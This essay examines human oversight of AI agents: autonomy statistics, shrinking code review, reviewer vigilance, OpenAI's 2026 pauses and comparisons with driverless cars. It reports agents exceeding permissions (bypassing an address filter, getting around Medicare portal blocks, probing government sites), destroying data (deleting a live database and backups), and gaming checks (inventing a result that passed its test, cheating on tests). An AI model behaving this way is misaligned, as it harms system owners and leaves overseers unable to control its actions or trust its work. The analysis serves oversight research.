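Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours, while acknowledging that horizons and running times aren't directly comparable. But an agent that fails half of its five-hour tasks shouldn't be left unsupervised for five hours, so short turns may reflect good judgement by users. Anthropic's stronger evidence comes from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on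 their hardest tasks doubled, while their average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the tool calls made by the customers' agents. The true share is probably lower, because Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

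Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Waghmare and Sufi rated more than half of the tools that change anything as irreversible, so agents evidently use safer tools far more often. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where much of the work is reading and editing files.

The sample still includes about 8,000 irreversible calls. If such calls were equally likely at every step, about 80% of runs with 200 calls would include at least one. In practice, a coding agent may make none all day while a customer-service agent makes dozens. Some of the 8,000 probably came from tests in which nothing real was at stake.

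### More code, thinner review

The clearest evidence of who now checks agents' work comes from software companies. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, a proposal that a colleague reads before it becomes part of the main program. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

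The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI accounted for only part of the increase. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same month, they estimated that AI multiplied pull requests by 1.46. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so even this estimate is uncertain.

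By the end, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review on average.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
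| An AI system reviewed it | About 19% | About 84% |
| The company merged it | 91% | 85% |

People reviewed more work in total, but a smaller share of it. If the earlier percentages describe early 2025, reviewers commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, while the number that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. Late in the period, the company began letting an AI system approve some changes without a person.

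The researchers found no sudden drop in quality. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, did not become a larger share of the work. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-labelled change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that never merged rose from 9% to 15%. Even a steady merge rate would be weak evidence of quality, because the company had changed who approves merges. None of these measures captures outages, hidden defects or code that is slowly becoming harder to maintain. The company was also an unusually favourable place to try AI, with no limit on what developers could spend on it.

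Open-source AI projects show a similar change in how closely people read code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) analysed public projects from 224 organisations. By June 2026, pull requests with traces of AI use received 36% as many reviewer comments per thousand lines as all pull requests had in early 2024. Pull requests with no detected AI use received 46% as many, though some of that code was probably AI-written too.

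People still reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without detected AI, the same share as in 2024, but they commented less. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, since a reviewer can read carefully and find nothing wrong. For accounts that used automation to submit hundreds of pull requests in a quarter, the share that anyone reviewed fell from about half to under 30%.

### Why releases have grown less than code

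In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and measured coding activity by counting commits. Tools that complete a programmer's lines raised the number of commits by 40%. The total increase reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents.

The increase shrank at each later stage. According to MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, developers who used AI started 50% more projects and made 30% more releases than those who didn't. For interactive agents alone, Kim, a reporter at IT Brew, gives increases of 741% in lines of code, 65% in pull requests and 20% in releases. The number of new apps in four large app marketplaces rose moderately, but total app use did not.

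Demirer and colleagues explain this by human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard formula shows what that implies. If *A* is the AI's contribution, *H* is people's contribution, and both have equal weight, output is

*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

The elasticity of 0.25 gives an exponent of (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. If *A* and *H* both start at 1, tripling *A* raises output by 24%, and making *A* unlimited raises it by only 26%, because people's contribution hasn't changed. The equal weights are only illustrative, but other weights give the same pattern.

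Agents' unreliability may cause part of this bottleneck. If agents made fewer mistakes, people would spend less time checking their code and could release more of it. But people also decide what to build, agree on designs and prepare releases, and the estimate doesn't separate those jobs from checking. More reliable agents also wouldn't give customers more time to use new apps.

### Inside the AI companies

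AI companies give their own agents longer tasks than most customers do. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses this term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that people had to intervene in over half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. Because that figure excludes failed tasks, the agents must have completed fewer than half of all such tasks unaided. An intervention could be as small as answering one question. By a rough calculation, only about one Waymo ride in fifty needs remote help, though a ride is much shorter than these tasks.

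Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026. By Anthropic's definition, an AI system leads when it does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects it and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all this without understanding the work.

Remarks by some AI researchers suggest that they no longer closely follow what their agents produce. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are individual accounts, and neither company publishes a measure of how well its staff understand what agents produce.

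Bodkin and colleagues propose a test of that understanding. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, the company would have to hold back every release that depended on it until they could. The auditors would need to check only a sample. If staff didn't understand one piece of work in ten, 22 random audits would have a 90% chance of finding at least one such piece. No company has yet tried the idea. People might approve work they hadn't understood and then study for the interview, although short notice would make that harder.

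### Safety drivers, remote assistants and reviewers

People have supervised driverless cars from the driver's seat and from a remote office. Agents can have both kinds of supervision, and a reviewer can also read their work afterwards.

| | Safety driver | Remote assistant | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the person acts | Within seconds, while the system is working | When the system asks for help | After the system has finished |
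| Equivalent for an agent | Someone who watches a run and can interrupt it | Someone who answers the agent's questions | Someone who reads a pull request or report |
| What the person tends to miss | Rare or very fast failures | Mistakes that the system doesn't notice | Harm during the run, and faults in work that they only skim |

A safety driver has to stay alert through long periods in which nothing goes wrong, and the one in Uber's fatal crash in Tempe did not. Bainbridge had already argued in 1983, as Bodkin and colleagues recount, that more automation can make a system harder to oversee, partly because the people in charge lose their skills. In randomised experiments in 2026, Shen and Tamkin found that developers who used AI while learning a new programming library ended up worse than those who didn't at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding bugs, all of which a reviewer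 needs to do.

Reviewers may become less likely to catch an agent's failures as those failures become rarer. A reviewer whose agent is 90% reliable finds a fault in about one of every ten pieces of work and has good reason to keep looking. At 99.9%, the reviewer may approve hundreds of sound pieces before seeing a faulty one.

Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that users approve 93% of requests for permission. Most of those requests may deserve approval, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. But Willison thinks that having people click "OK" every few steps will not make an agent safe. He prefers Anthropic's auto mode, in which software decides whether an action can go ahead, though he notes that it would not have prevented the action in 11% of the cases he discusses.

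Agents' speed also makes them hard to supervise. One agent deleted PocketOS's database and backups in nine seconds, and a person watching several agents at once might not have had the right window open.

A remote assistant doesn't have to watch continuously if the system calls when it needs help. Anthropic's data on this are fairly encouraging. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of those stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not have been asking at the right moments. An agent that is confidently wrong won't ask at all, and in the runs studied in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, agents showed no sign of noticing their first mistake more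 than a third of the time.

Reviewers can take their time, and they don't depend on the agent to report problems. But they usually see what the agent produced rather than what it did. In the same study, the agent that deleted the only copy of an experiment passed its test, and so did one that invented a result instead of calculating it. A pull request lists changes to the program's files, so it might not show that the agent deleted a directory elsewhere on the machine.

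Reading the whole run would help. In that study, two people separately marked the first mistake in each run. Their agreement was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step the first mistake was, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But few companies could afford to have people read thousands of such long runs.

AI reviewers are cheap enough to read everything, but they make mistakes. When six leading models judged whether each run had failed, all six were biased, some toward flagging sound runs as failures and others toward missing real failures. The company in He and colleagues' study relied on AI review for most of its pull requests. Its AI reviewers may have been more accurate, because they read short code changes rather than long runs.

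Companies can also make human review more effective. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. A reviewer who is accountable for a change may therefore read it more closely than one who must clear a queue of 40 by the end of the day.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its work in August and September 2026 after its agents reached systems outside their test environments. In August it began a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

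OpenAI's September pause was broader. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and sent a question to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents in the summer, when agents probed US government websites.

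Both August pauses had ended by early September. OpenAI said it would end the later pause and resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, but it gave no date. News reports up to 7 October did not mention a restart, so that pause may still have been in force.

On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to the actions and systems that its instructions allowed.

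A company can still use a model internally after cancelling its release. Bodkin and colleagues note that AI companies use new models internally before the public can, and that recent serious incidents involved models that weren't yet public. Rules that apply only at release would miss this internal use.

Cruise needed the regulator's agreement before it could carry passengers in driverless cars in California again, whereas OpenAI decided for itself when to pause and set its own condition for resuming. That let OpenAI act without waiting for an investigation, but outsiders have little way to check whether it has met the condition.

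### Competence and staying within instructions

The failures at Cruise and OpenAI also differed in kind. Cruise's car misread a collision, so it failed at a task it was allowed to perform. An agent that gets past a barrier may be performing its task very well, but by means that nobody allowed.

| | Stayed within its instructions | Went outside its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Got the result it was set to get | An agent fixes a bug on its own branch, and the tests pass | OpenAI's agent got around the blocks on Australia's Medicare portal and opened the files |
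| Made a damaging mistake | Cruise's car pulled over with a pedestrian underneath | PocketOS's agent deleted a live database while working on a staging copy |

Karpathy's march of nines is about competence, which can improve rapidly without making agents stay within their instructions. A model could complete 99.999% of its tasks and still do some of them in forbidden ways. Ordinary tests may even reward this, as GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating showed.

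It isn't clear whether more capable models are better at staying within their instructions. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models broke the rules of customer-service tasks much less often than older ones. But those rules were part of the task, and the agents weren't trying to get past a technical barrier. More capable agents can also find more ways around such barriers.

Companies got driverless cars onto the road by restricting where and under what conditions they drive. Waymo sets the boundary of its service area, and its cars don't look for a way across it to finish a ride sooner. But an AI agent that is refused a request during a task may try to get around the refusal. Written instructions are therefore a weak boundary, as PocketOS found. A company can enforce the boundary better by giving the agent only the passwords and permissions its task requires and keeping the rest on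 machines the agent can't reach.

People also need records of what the agent did, because breaking the rules may not show in the finished work. Someone who read only the agent's findings on Australian medicine spending would have had little reason to suspect how it obtained them.
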